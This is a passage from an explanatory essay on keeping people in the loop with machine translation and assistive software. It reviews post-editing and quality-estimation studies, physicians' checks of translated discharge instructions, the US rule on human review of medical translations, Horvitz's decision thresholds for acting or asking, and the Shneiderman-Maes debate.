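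After Green graduated in 2015, he and John DeNero turned the prototype into a commercial product called Lilt, according to Green's post *Lilt* on a translators' forum. *Predictive Translation Memory in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2020) gives the company's case for keeping a person in the loop, which is that no machine translation system can guarantee correctness and a mistake can damage a client's reputation.

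Briva-Iglesias compared interactive translation with post-editing again, using Lilt, with 11 professionals who translated from English into Spanish over two weeks. This time the interactive method was significantly faster. Its translations were also more fluent and equally accurate, and the translators preferred it because they felt more in control. Earlier work had hinted at this change. Researchers on the CasMaCat project had projected that interactive users would overtake post-editors after nine or ten weeks of practice, though they had no data from those weeks, and a 2017 study found an average advantage of 2 per cent for the interactive method. Better translation systems and quicker responses probably helped as well. The result is not conclusive, because the study was small, covered one language pair and used a tool designed around the interactive method, but it weakens the claim that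 giving translators more control must slow them down.

### Better drafts and editing time

A better machine draft may save a post-editor less time than its quality suggests if most of her work is checking. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* with 15 professional post-editors who worked from English into Czech. The drafts came from 13 neural systems, and the researchers mixed in a finished human translation and some passages with no translation. They graded the systems with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

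Post-editors made fewer changes to drafts from better systems, but editing those drafts was not reliably less work. Google's drafts had the highest score, 37.6, and took 4.5 seconds a word to edit. Another system's drafts scored 37.4 but took 8.0 seconds a word. The weakest system's drafts scored 25.4 and took 5.1 seconds, which was still faster than translating from scratch, at 6.0 seconds. The post-editors were quickest with the human translation, at 3.2 seconds, although they hadn't been told which draft it was.

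These times are noisy. Each system's eight documents went to eight different post-editors, so a slow editor could make a good system look bad. The results also depend on how the researchers removed breaks from the recorded times. Zouhar and colleagues conclude only that translation firms should not expect small improvements in a system's score to save much editing time. Most of their systems were similar in quality, and a large improvement may still save a lot of time.

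The post-editors improved the drafts. Seventeen reviewers marked the remaining errors by severity and added up the marks to give each sentence an error score. The unedited output of one of the strongest systems averaged 0.83. After post-editing, that system's output averaged 0.28, well below the 0.61 for passages the post-editors had translated from scratch. The post-editors and the system together seem to have done better than either alone, though differences between translators make this comparison less certain too.

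### Trusting a stored translation

A translator can also get a wrong suggestion from a translation memory. In a 2005 experiment by Lynne Bowker, one group worked without a memory, another had a normal one, and a third had one in which she had planted errors. Zampieri and Vela (2014), in *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators' Performance*, summarise her conclusion that translators who use a memory under time pressure tend not to be critical enough of its suggestions. This is automation bias among people who could have spotted the errors by reading the original. Bowker called the experiment a pilot, so it shows the danger but doesn't establish how common it is.

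Partial matches carry a similar risk. A partial match is a good translation of a slightly different sentence, so it may read perfectly and still have the wrong meaning. In a pilot with eight professionals, who were not told which suggestions were which, Guerberof (2009) found that they worked faster and better from machine translations than from stored translations of sentences 80 to 90 per cent similar to the new ones. Yet the Czech post-editors told Zouhar and colleagues that they clearly preferred partial matches of about this quality to machine output, a trust that does not fit Guerberof's results.

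### Highlighting the words that may be wrong

Unlike a partial match from a translation memory, machine output has no stored sentence to compare with, so a program has to estimate where the errors are. Word-level quality estimation marks the words that are probably wrong. According to Kay's argument about checking, a reliable marker should save more work than a better draft.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 42 professionals on translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Twenty-four did the main post-editing task, which consisted of 325 short passages from social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Six others had already post-edited the same texts, and the remaining 12 rated the quality of the results.

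The 24 editors worked in four groups, each with one fast, one average and one slow editor per language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw best-case highlights, which marked the words that at least two of the three earlier post-editors had changed. The third saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked. The fourth saw highlights based on the translation system's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the system ten times with random parts switched off and highlighted the words whose probability varied most from run to run.

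Before they made the highlights, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts. They removed a negation, swapped two numbers, and inserted several wrong acronyms. The table shows what happened to these errors. Its last two columns give the average number of major errors of any kind that raters found in a sample of each translator's finished work. The unedited drafts had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

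| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Best case | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| System's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Highlights helped editors catch the planted errors. Each group had six editors with 13 errors each to find, or 78 chances per group, and the groups with highlights caught roughly 13 to 15 more than the group without. These included several wrong acronyms that nobody caught without highlights.

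But editors did not always correct the errors that were highlighted. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet the editors who saw its highlights left 40 per cent of the errors in place. One planted error changed a medical finding from "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Both automatic methods highlighted it in both languages. Two of the six editors with uncertainty highlights corrected it, as did three of the six with the trained model's highlights and three of the six with no highlights.

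The other major errors followed no clear pattern. Italian editors with automatic highlights left more of them than those with no highlights, and Dutch editors did worse with the best-case highlights than with none. Each average covers only three people, so one careless editor can shift it. The raters' overall quality scores also showed no notable difference between the groups.

No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster, and speed depended more on the editor than on the kind of highlight. Afterwards, everyone edited similar texts without highlights so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. Two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long. The same share were faster with them on social media posts, some up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors stop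 to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

Highlights also changed how much the translators edited. The Italian translators changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while the Dutch translators changed about a third less. Most of the translators nevertheless believed the highlights had not influenced them.

Few of the editors found the highlights useful, and some called them a distraction. Others noticed that the highlights had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, as Kay's argument predicts. Even with the best-case highlights, about half of what the editors changed was outside the highlighted words.

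Pointing checkers to likely mistakes can help them catch more errors, but does not by itself let them check less. Designers also need to help the checker judge a highlighted word, since colour alone doesn't explain what might be wrong. Sarti and colleagues propose showing a suggested correction next to each highlight. That could make errors easier to recognise, but it would also give translators more machine output that they might accept too readily.

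The trial leaves part of Kay's argument untested. Even the best-case highlights missed 35 per cent of the planted errors, so nobody worked with the complete marker he had in mind. The drafts came from NLLB, a neural system much smaller than today's large language models. The editing screen had no dictionary or translation memory, which may have made highlighted terms slower to check than in a translator's usual software.

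### Pay and control over the work

Whether a time saving benefits the translator depends on how clients pay her. Koponen describes two common ways of pricing post-editing. Clients pay by the hour, or they use a scale like the one for translation memories and pay less for a sentence that should need less work. The second method requires an accurate estimate of the work. The number of changes is a poor guide to effort, because a translator may spend a long time on a sentence before deciding to leave it alone.

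Suppose a client pays 10 cents a word for translation from scratch and 6 cents for post-editing. A translator who manages 500 words an hour from scratch earns 50 dollars. To earn the same by post-editing, she has to finish 833 words an hour, 67 per cent more. The average gain at Autodesk would be just enough. But gains varied widely between translators, and one whose speed rose by only 30 per cent would earn 39 dollars an hour. If the draft is poor, she is not paid for the extra time it takes, even though the client or agency chose the system.

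Payment by the word can also discourage careful methods. In their 2014 trial, Green and colleagues paid 8.5 cents a word for both methods. Translators working from French took 19 per cent longer with the interactive method, so they earned about 16 per cent less an hour using it, although the raters slightly preferred the results. A translator who isn't paid for the time likewise has little incentive to look up every highlighted medical term.

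Opinions of post-editing differ. *Beyond Post-Editing* (2015), an article in the American Translators Association's magazine, the *ATA Chronicle*, criticizes it for often forcing people to correct the machine's mistakes, much as Kay had warned. The translators in the *QE4PE* trial had more mixed views when Sarti and colleagues asked them about it. Several valued the speed and consistency, and one called it an opportunity. Another felt less in touch with the texts and said that the work often pays badly, and a third worried about losing work altogether.

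Translators also complain of fatigue and a loss of control when post-editing, according to Briva-Iglesias. The interactive method addresses the loss of control by letting translators decide how each sentence begins and reject any suggestion by typing over it. They still don't choose the rate or the deadline, and Bowker's experiment suggests that a tight deadline is enough to make translators less critical of what the software offers.

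## Translation for people who cannot read the result

A doctor in an American emergency department is discharging a patient who reads only Chinese. She types his instructions in English, and Google Translate returns a page of Chinese that she can't read. She is formally in the loop, because the patient gets the page only when she hands it to him, but she can't check it against what she wrote. If the hospital added an "approve" button, her pressing it would not be evidence that the translation was right.

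*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97 per cent of machine translation users are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in Britain, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, usually without formal training.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier check of Google's translations of emergency department discharge instructions, in which 2 per cent of the Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of the Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm. If such errors occurred independently at the Chinese rate, ten sentences would have a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one.

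### Substitutes for reading

The doctor needs evidence about the Chinese translation in a form she can understand. A quality estimation program can compare the translation with the source text and grade it. She can read the grade in a second, but she can't check it any more than she could check the translation. Lay users also find numerical grades hard to interpret, as Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) note in *Translation in the Hands of Many*.

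Back-translation helps a user who cannot read Chinese check a translation into it. The program translates its Chinese output back into English, and the user compares that with the original. Doctors already do this with ordinary translation apps. In a newer method, a language model writes questions about the original, answers them from each English text, and shows the user where the answers differ.

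A hospital can also have people translate and check a set of standard sentences in advance for doctors to choose from. Carpuat and colleagues cite work on such vetted phrases, including BabelDr, a tool tried at Geneva University Hospitals. As with a translation memory, though, the set may contain no sentence that fits the patient's situation, and a doctor in a hurry may pick one that only nearly fits.

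Finally, she can send the text to a qualified translator, who can read both versions. That costs money and may take hours. If she sends only the doubtful translations, she needs a way to identify them.

### One sentence, there and back

An invented example shows how back-translation can either reveal an error or hide it. A doctor writes "Take one tablet once a day" for a patient who reads Spanish, and the program leaves "once" untranslated. In Spanish, *once* means eleven.

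| Spanish text | What the patient reads | Back-translation | What the doctor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tome una tableta once al día | One tablet, eleven a day | Take one tablet eleven times a day | Something is badly wrong |
| Tome una tableta once al día | One tablet, eleven a day | Take one tablet once a day | The translation is fine |
| Tome una tableta una vez al día | One tablet, once a day | Take one bar once a day | Something is wrong |

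The Spanish is identical in the first two rows. In the second, the program translated an odd Spanish sentence back into the English that someone most probably meant, which corrected the mistake in the English but not in the Spanish. The doctor therefore sees a perfect match even though the patient has a dangerous instruction. In the last row the Spanish is correct, but *tableta* can also mean a bar of chocolate, and translating it back introduced an error.

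Translation researchers have long criticised back-translation for these reasons. Mehandru and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and others, in which people used machine translation to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Back-translation greatly increased their confidence in the translations but did not improve the translations.

### How physicians judged discharge instructions

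Mehandru and colleagues compared back-translation with quality grades in an experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, choosing many because they were likely to be mistranslated, and ran them through Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine of the 28 as carrying a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk.

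The physicians first saw each sentence with only its Chinese translation, and decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then saw the sentences again with one of two aids. Thirty-five physicians, assigned at random, got a back-translation. The other 30 got a quality label for each translation: consistent with the original, keeps most of its meaning, or keeps only some of it. Mehandru and colleagues told all the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal worries.

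The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A decision made with full confidence, 5 out of 5, scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A decision made with a confidence of 2 scored 0.4 if right and −0.4 if wrong. Expressed as a percentage, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

Averages of this kind treat a needlessly withheld translation as equal to a dangerous one handed over. On the riskier sentences, back-translation did much better:

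| English original | Clinical risk of the Chinese | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The quality program had indicated to physicians that both high-risk translations kept most of the original meaning. That may have been true, but it is not reassuring if the missing part is a dose. The program gave its worst label to the epilepsy sentence, in which a human reader translated the Chinese diagnosis back into English as "seizure of seizure". A fifth of the physicians who saw that label would still have handed the translation over.

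Back-translation's advantage may come partly from making physicians more cautious in general. Physicians who had it judged inadequate translations more accurately, and adequate ones less accurately, than physicians who had quality labels. Someone who refused all 28 translations would also have caught every bad one. The harm from this caution depends on what the patient gets instead. Refusing a good translation does little harm if a translator can produce a correct page within the hour, but it may do a lot if the patient goes home with nothing in writing.

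The physicians preferred the quality estimation labels. They rated their confidence in using their tool in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5 for quality estimation and 1.6 for back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two. Their experiment used one language pair, one translation system and few sentences, so the percentages would probably change with other material. It also did not include patients, who may misunderstand even a correct translation.

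### Comparing answers

Back-translation leaves the doctor to hunt for differences between two English texts, many of them harmless changes of wording. The question method tries to point her to the ones that matter. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a version in which a language model first lists the facts in the original sentence. A second program discards any that contradict the sentence, and a language model turns the rest into questions. It answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The overall score is the average similarity of the answers:

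score = (1/N) Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ)

N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the answer to question i based on the original, bᵢ is the answer based on the back-translation, and D measures how similar the two answers are.

For the tablet sentence, the model might generate questions about how many tablets to take each time and how often. If the back-translation reads "eleven times a day", the first pair of answers matches and the second does not. With D set to 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the score is 0.5. The doctor also sees the mismatched answers, "once a day" and "eleven times a day", and can tell how serious the mismatch is without knowing Spanish.

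But if the back-translation has repaired the error, both pairs match and the score is a perfect 1. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is unlikely to mask errors this way and will at worst add false alarms. The tablet example shows only that masking is possible, so a hospital would have to measure how often it happens with its own texts.

The method distinguished minor planted errors from serious ones well. Ki and colleagues altered correct translations of COVID-19 material in five languages and scored similarity by the words the answers shared. Translations with spelling mistakes averaged 0.815, and those with changed meanings averaged 0.496. Errors made by translation systems in biomedical texts were harder to tell apart. Translations with only trivial faults averaged 0.736, and those with critical ones averaged 0.688.

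In a simulation on the biomedical texts, with no people involved in the decisions, a rule based on this score decided whether to accept each translation. Its decisions agreed with professional translators' error ratings 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best competing automatic measure. A simpler rule that rejected a translation for a single mismatched answer agreed only 42 per cent of the time, presumably because so many mismatches are differences of wording. This is a reason to show people the answers and let them judge the mismatches themselves.

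### Deciding whether to share a translation

The same three researchers then tested the method on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and wanting to pass it on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, participants decided whether the Spanish translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe.

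Two of the four kinds of feedback assessed the translation directly: highlights of suspected errors in the Spanish, and a short evaluation by a language model. The other two, a back-translation and a table of questions and answers, gave people material to compare for themselves.

| Feedback | Right decisions, alone | Right decisions, with feedback | Unsafe translations caught, with feedback | Right decisions changed to wrong |
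|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Everything except the highlights significantly improved both accuracy and accuracy weighted by confidence. Highlights had helped professional editors catch planted errors, but these participants could not read the highlighted words. One wrote, "I can't see this being helpful to anyone except people who already know Spanish."

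People caught about as many unsafe translations with the model's assessment as with the question table. But with the assessment they accepted only 71 per cent of safe translations, compared with 85 per cent with the table, and they more often abandoned a correct decision. People rated the two equally helpful.

Ki and colleagues conclude that the question table worked best. The group that used it had the highest final score, but it had also started highest. Back-translation raised scores by 11.3 percentage points and the table raised them by 10.6, and the difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. With about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

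Back-translation clearly helped here, though it had not raised the physicians' overall score, perhaps because the translations contained different kinds of errors. The Spanish sentences were human translations, and a language model had added errors to some of them. Sentences altered this way are usually fluent, and the changed meaning is easy to see in the English back-translation. Google's Chinese discharge instructions contained the system's own mistakes with medical language, which may be garbled or corrected when translated back.

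Without feedback, participants did little better than chance on the translations that needed review. Even with the best feedback, they would have shared about three in ten of them. These tools help senders make better-informed decisions, but few hospitals would accept that failure rate for drug doses.

Every tool in these experiments helps the person who wrote the text. An English back-translation doesn't help the patient, who can read the Chinese but not the English. Doctors have an older method called teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in his own words. Across a language barrier, teach-back still requires an interpreter or machine translation, but it tests whether he has understood the instructions, which a correct translation does not guarantee.

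### Designing for people outside the profession

Savoldi and colleagues argue that researchers have built and tested machine translation mainly around professionals, whose needs are a poor guide to everyone else's. Someone who can't read one of the languages is more exposed to errors and tends to take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Language models make this worse because their output sounds confident even when it is wrong.

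Their case rests on three needs. Usability means judging a system by whether it helps people do what they set out to do, which includes finding how poor the output can be before it stops being useful. Trust has to match how reliable the output is. Literacy means knowing enough about machine translation to work around its faults, for example by writing short sentences. The epilepsy instruction from the physicians' experiment ran a diagnosis and a treatment plan together without a full stop, and ended with "clonazepam bridge". A doctor who had learned to write for translation might have put the diagnosis, the drug names and the number of days in separate sentences, which would also help an English-speaking patient.

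People in a hurry skip what they learned in training, and the most vulnerable users are the hardest to reach with it. Savoldi and colleagues cite evidence that people dislike having flawed translations blocked and would rather get a warning and some guidance. A warning helps the doctor only if the screen also offers a next step, such as rewording the sentence, choosing a prepared phrase or calling a translator.

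Carpuat and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from translation studies, human-computer interaction and machine translation, propose a design programme to address similar concerns. Designers would first study where people use translations and how an error could affect them. A reader who wants the gist of a news story can tolerate mistakes that would be dangerous on a medicine label. Designers would then work with users on prototypes and test each version on the real task. For a tool that translates discharge instructions, the test would have to show that patients understood what to do.

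Carpuat and colleagues also want translation software to take in a brief like the one professional translators ask for, which sets out a text's purpose and readers. The software might then adjust the vocabulary, explain an unfamiliar term, or show the output of two translation systems side by side so that disagreements stand out. Carpuat and colleagues cite Kay's cooperative system as a forerunner, but its user was a translator who could judge every suggestion. The doctor can supply a brief and still not know whether the software followed it, so their programme needs the risk feedback tested in the experiments above. Most of its other proposals have not yet been tested with lay users.

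### The American rule on human review

American regulators have decided that feedback to the doctor is not enough for some medical texts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires those programmes to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care.

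The regulation, 45 CFR 92.201 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), requires a provider that uses machine translation to have a qualified human translator review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions for taking epilepsy drugs plainly meet at least one of these conditions. A doctor who carefully reads a back-translation and finds no errors has still not satisfied the rule.

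Under similar earlier rules, HHS accepted automated translation as the sole tool for written documents only if a qualified translator checked the result and edited it as needed, according to the trade publication Slator. The current rule took effect on 5 July 2024, according to Dynamic Language, a language services company.

The review duty was still in the code on 20 July 2026, but its status in late 2026 is less certain. The Justice Department issued new guidance on language access in 2025. The National Immigration Law Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) that the underlying legal duties survived it. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) reported on a final rule that changes how HHS enforces Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national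 origin. HHS will no longer treat a policy as discriminatory because of its unequal effects alone. That change does not by itself remove the explicit duty to have translations reviewed, but it could affect how willing HHS is to enforce language access, and the duty itself could later be amended.

The objection that the rule is too burdensome rests mainly on the wait for a translator. If she needs 20 seconds to compare a sentence with its translation, she can check a page of 15 sentences in five minutes. But the hospital needs someone who reads the right language when the patient is leaving, which may be three in the morning. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* summarises a report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, which found that providers struggle to find qualified translators and interpreters, especially for less common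 languages. The regulation allows unqualified interpreters as a stopgap in some emergencies but makes no such exception for unreviewed machine translations. A hospital that follows the rule strictly may therefore send some patients home without a written translation.

According to the Commission's report, access to professional interpreters can shorten hospital stays and reduce readmissions, saving more than the interpreters cost. This suggests that good communication can pay for itself, but the finding concerns spoken interpreting and does not show that reviewing written translations would also pay for itself. Prepared phrases would lower the cost of review, because a translator could review a standard sentence once and doctors could use it many times.

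The scope of the duty is also disputed. Almost any clinical document contains technical language, so read literally, the duty covers nearly everything a doctor writes. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes a definition of machine translation as text-based, which leaves spoken conversations to a separate duty to offer a qualified interpreter. The regulation applies to health programmes, not to someone who forwards translated health advice to a neighbour.

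Compliance is also hard to verify. Dynamic Language, which has a commercial interest in the problem, claims that most organisations could not show from their records which translations a human had reviewed. The doctor needs these records too, because she cannot read Chinese. If the hospital's system doesn't record who reviewed a page and which version they saw, she cannot tell a checked translation from an unchecked one.

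## Rules for when software should act, ask or wait

A hospital that wants to send only its doubtful translations to a translator has to decide how doubtful a translation must be. Kay's 1980 plan gave no threshold for when the program should interrupt the translator. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate one for mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the next step.

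### Lookout

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tested his ideas on Lookout, an assistant for the company's e-mail program, Outlook. Suppose a colleague writes on Monday to suggest meeting "tomorrow at three", and the user opens the message on Tuesday. Lookout would interpret "tomorrow" as Tuesday, open her calendar and fill in an appointment for three o'clock that day. She could then correct the details and save it.

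Before acting, Lookout estimated how likely the user was to want its help. Its developers had trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. Depending on the probability the classifier gave to a new message, Lookout did nothing, asked the user whether she wanted help, or acted without asking.

Horvitz listed 12 design principles. These six bear most directly on when a program should step in:

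| Principle | What Lookout did |
|---|---|
| Weigh the costs and benefits of acting | It compared the probability with thresholds that the user could change |
| Respect the user's attention | It waited longer before offering help with a long message |
| Do less when unsure, but do it correctly | It opened the right week if it could not identify the day |
| Make poor guesses cheap | Its question disappeared if she ignored it |
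| Let the user start and stop the service | She could click an icon to call it up at any time |
| Keep learning | It saved the messages that led her to open her calendar as new training examples |

Horvitz's team set the delay by observing how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar. That time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. But Horvitz reported no trial of whether Lookout saved its users time, so the case for his approach rests on the reasoning behind it.

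### The thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment, and set the value of doing nothing at zero. Suppose a wanted appointment is worth 1 to her because it saves her some typing, and an unwanted one costs her 4 because it interrupts her reading and she has to get rid of it. These numbers are invented, but any others would work the same way. The expected value of acting is:

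p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

The expected gain is positive when p, the probability that the program is right, is above 0.8. At 0.7, the program would be right about seven messages in ten, but the user would still be worse off, because three losses of 4 add up to more than seven gains of 1.

The program can also ask. Suppose the distraction of being asked is a loss of 0.2 for her, whatever she answers. If she says yes, she gets the appointment, and if she says no, nothing more happens. The expected value of asking is therefore p − 0.2.

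| Probability that she wants it | Value of waiting | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Act |

Asking becomes better than waiting when p exceeds 0.2. Acting becomes better than asking when 5p − 4 exceeds p − 0.2, which happens when p exceeds 0.95. In general, if the benefit is B, the loss is L and the penalty for asking is c, the program should start asking when p reaches c/B and start acting without asking when p reaches 1 − c/L.

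| Loss from an unwanted action | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.99 | 0.99 |

When errors do more harm, only the upper threshold, between asking and acting, rises. The lower one, between waiting and asking, stays where it is because a program that asks does nothing unless the user says yes. When errors do very little harm, the program has no reason to ask.

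The harm from acting wrongly or failing to help also varies with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, and less annoying on a large screen where it covers nothing important. If the user is in a hurry, missing help matters more, so the program should act at a lower probability that she wants it.

Designers can make errors less harmful too. Lookout filled in the appointment but left the user to save it, so a wrong guess wasted a few seconds of her time. If it had also sent her colleague an acceptance, she might have had to apologise for missing a meeting she never agreed to, and the program would have needed a much higher confidence threshold for acting.

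All this assumes that she answers correctly. If she has got used to clicking "yes" and approves one in four of the actions she does not want, the value of asking falls to 2p − 1.2. The program should then wait when the probability is below 0.6, ask when it is between 0.6 and about 0.93, and act without asking above that. Careless answers therefore narrow, at both ends, the range in which the program should ask. The program may be partly causing them by asking too often. The calculation subtracts 0.2 for each question but leaves out how a hundred questions affect the care with which she reads the next one. The permission prompts in coding agents have the same weakness.

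### Deferral

Lookout asked its user what she wanted, which only she knew. Other tasks, such as deciding whether an insurance claim is valid, have a right answer that both the program and the person may miss. A program that judges claims can send some of them to an employee, which is called deferral, but it should consider how likely she is to be right as well as how likely it is to be right itself.

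Let q be the chance that the program is right about a claim and h the chance that the employee is right. If an error costs E and her time costs c, the program should defer when:

(h − q) × E > c

If an error costs 100 dollars and her time costs 5, she has to be more than 5 percentage points likelier to be right than the program. The program's own doubt is not a sufficient reason to defer. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims and the employee has time to look at ten:

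| Kind of claim | Number | Program right | Employee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 98% | 96% |
| Illegible receipt | 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Unusual, with clear documents | 10 | 70% | 95% |

The program alone would make 8.6 errors on average, and the employee alone would make 7.7 if she had time for every claim. If the program sends her the ten claims it is least sure about, she gets the illegible receipts. She can't read them either, so the total stays at 8.6 and the insurer has paid for her time. If the program sends her the unusual claims instead, the total falls to 6.1, and the pair achieves complementarity, meaning they make fewer errors together than either would alone.

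To get this result, engineers can train the program on past claims that include both the employee's decisions and the right answers, so that it learns where she does better. Researchers call this learning to defer, and have applied it to tasks such as reading mammograms. The right answers need to come from an independent source, because if the insurer treats the employee's own past decisions as correct, the program will learn that she is never wrong.

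Her accuracy can also change once the system is running. An employee who sees only unusual claims may get worse at judging ordinary ones, just as Bainbridge's operators lost skill when they stopped running the plant. If too many claims arrive at once, she may rush them, and then the old figures for h will be too high.

### Probabilities and costs

Both calculations depend on calibrated probabilities. Suppose Lookout gives each message in a group a 0.96 probability that the user wants an appointment, and therefore acts without asking, but she wants one for only 75 per cent of them. Each action then loses her 0.25 on average, which is worse than doing nothing, while a question would have gained her 0.55.

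Calibration matters most near the thresholds, where it can be hardest to check. When the harm of an unwanted action is set at 20, the program should act only if its confidence is above 0.99. If its designers test it on 100 messages for which it reports 99 per cent confidence and find one mistake, the result matches the reported confidence. But a program that is right only 97 per cent of the time would make no more than one mistake in about a fifth of such tests. The designers need many more examples, and they often have the fewest examples of serious errors.

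Replacing the classifier with a language model would not remove the problem. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, not to whether someone wants a meeting in her calendar. Designers can prompt it for a confidence estimate in words or figures, but that estimate is also generated text and may be wrong. Even a model that was well calibrated on exam questions might misjudge what one user wants done with one message. Designers would have to compare its confidence estimates with what users accept, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

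How good or bad each outcome is depends on judgement. Lookout's users could enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a view about those values. Someone who never wants questions and tells a program to act when it is more than 90% sure the action is wanted is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. When a program decides which cases to pass to a person, its mistakes may harm someone other than the person who set the values. An insurer that counts only its own money will treat wrongly rejecting a valid claim as a minor error, and its program will send too few rejections to an employee.

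### The 1997 debate

Horvitz was writing soon after a public argument about whether programs should take the initiative at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates that Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes held that year. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, in which people work on visible objects and see the effect of each action at once. Maes argued for software agents that learn a person's interests and act for that person while they do something else.

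Shneiderman showed a program that plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The limit was 25 days, and many cases had gone over it. His team also saw odd lines of dots, which they first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing drugs. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

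Maes replied that most people were not trained analysts with well-organised data, and that the World Wide Web changed daily and held more than they could keep track of. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask 12 dollars for a CD, go no lower than 9 and finish within two months, and it would negotiate with buyers. The student gave up control of the haggling, but the price floor limited how much a bad decision by the agent could cost her.

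Maes answered the objection that a well-designed interface is better than an agent by saying that she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. She conceded that people who hand over a task don't learn to do it, but she didn't mind that as long as they could always get an agent or a mechanic. This is reasonable for a car, but help isn't always available. Bainbridge's operators, for example, had to take over precisely when the automation was no longer available.

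Maes and Shneiderman moved closer as they talked. Maes said that agents needed a good direct-manipulation interface alongside them, and that users had to understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted that a program could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, if what the user saw stayed predictable. They still disagreed about language. Shneiderman thought that calling software an intelligent agent made people feel less responsible for what it did, while Maes saw no difference in this respect between agents and other software.

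When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had chosen problems where mistakes did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might help. Horvitz's thresholds explain much of their disagreement, because an agent needs to be far more certain to act in a cockpit than to recommend a web page, where a mistake does almost no harm.

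### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers do not have to choose between automation and human control. He drew them as separate axes, so that a system could score high on both, and criticised the familiar scale on which a system gains automation only as people lose control.

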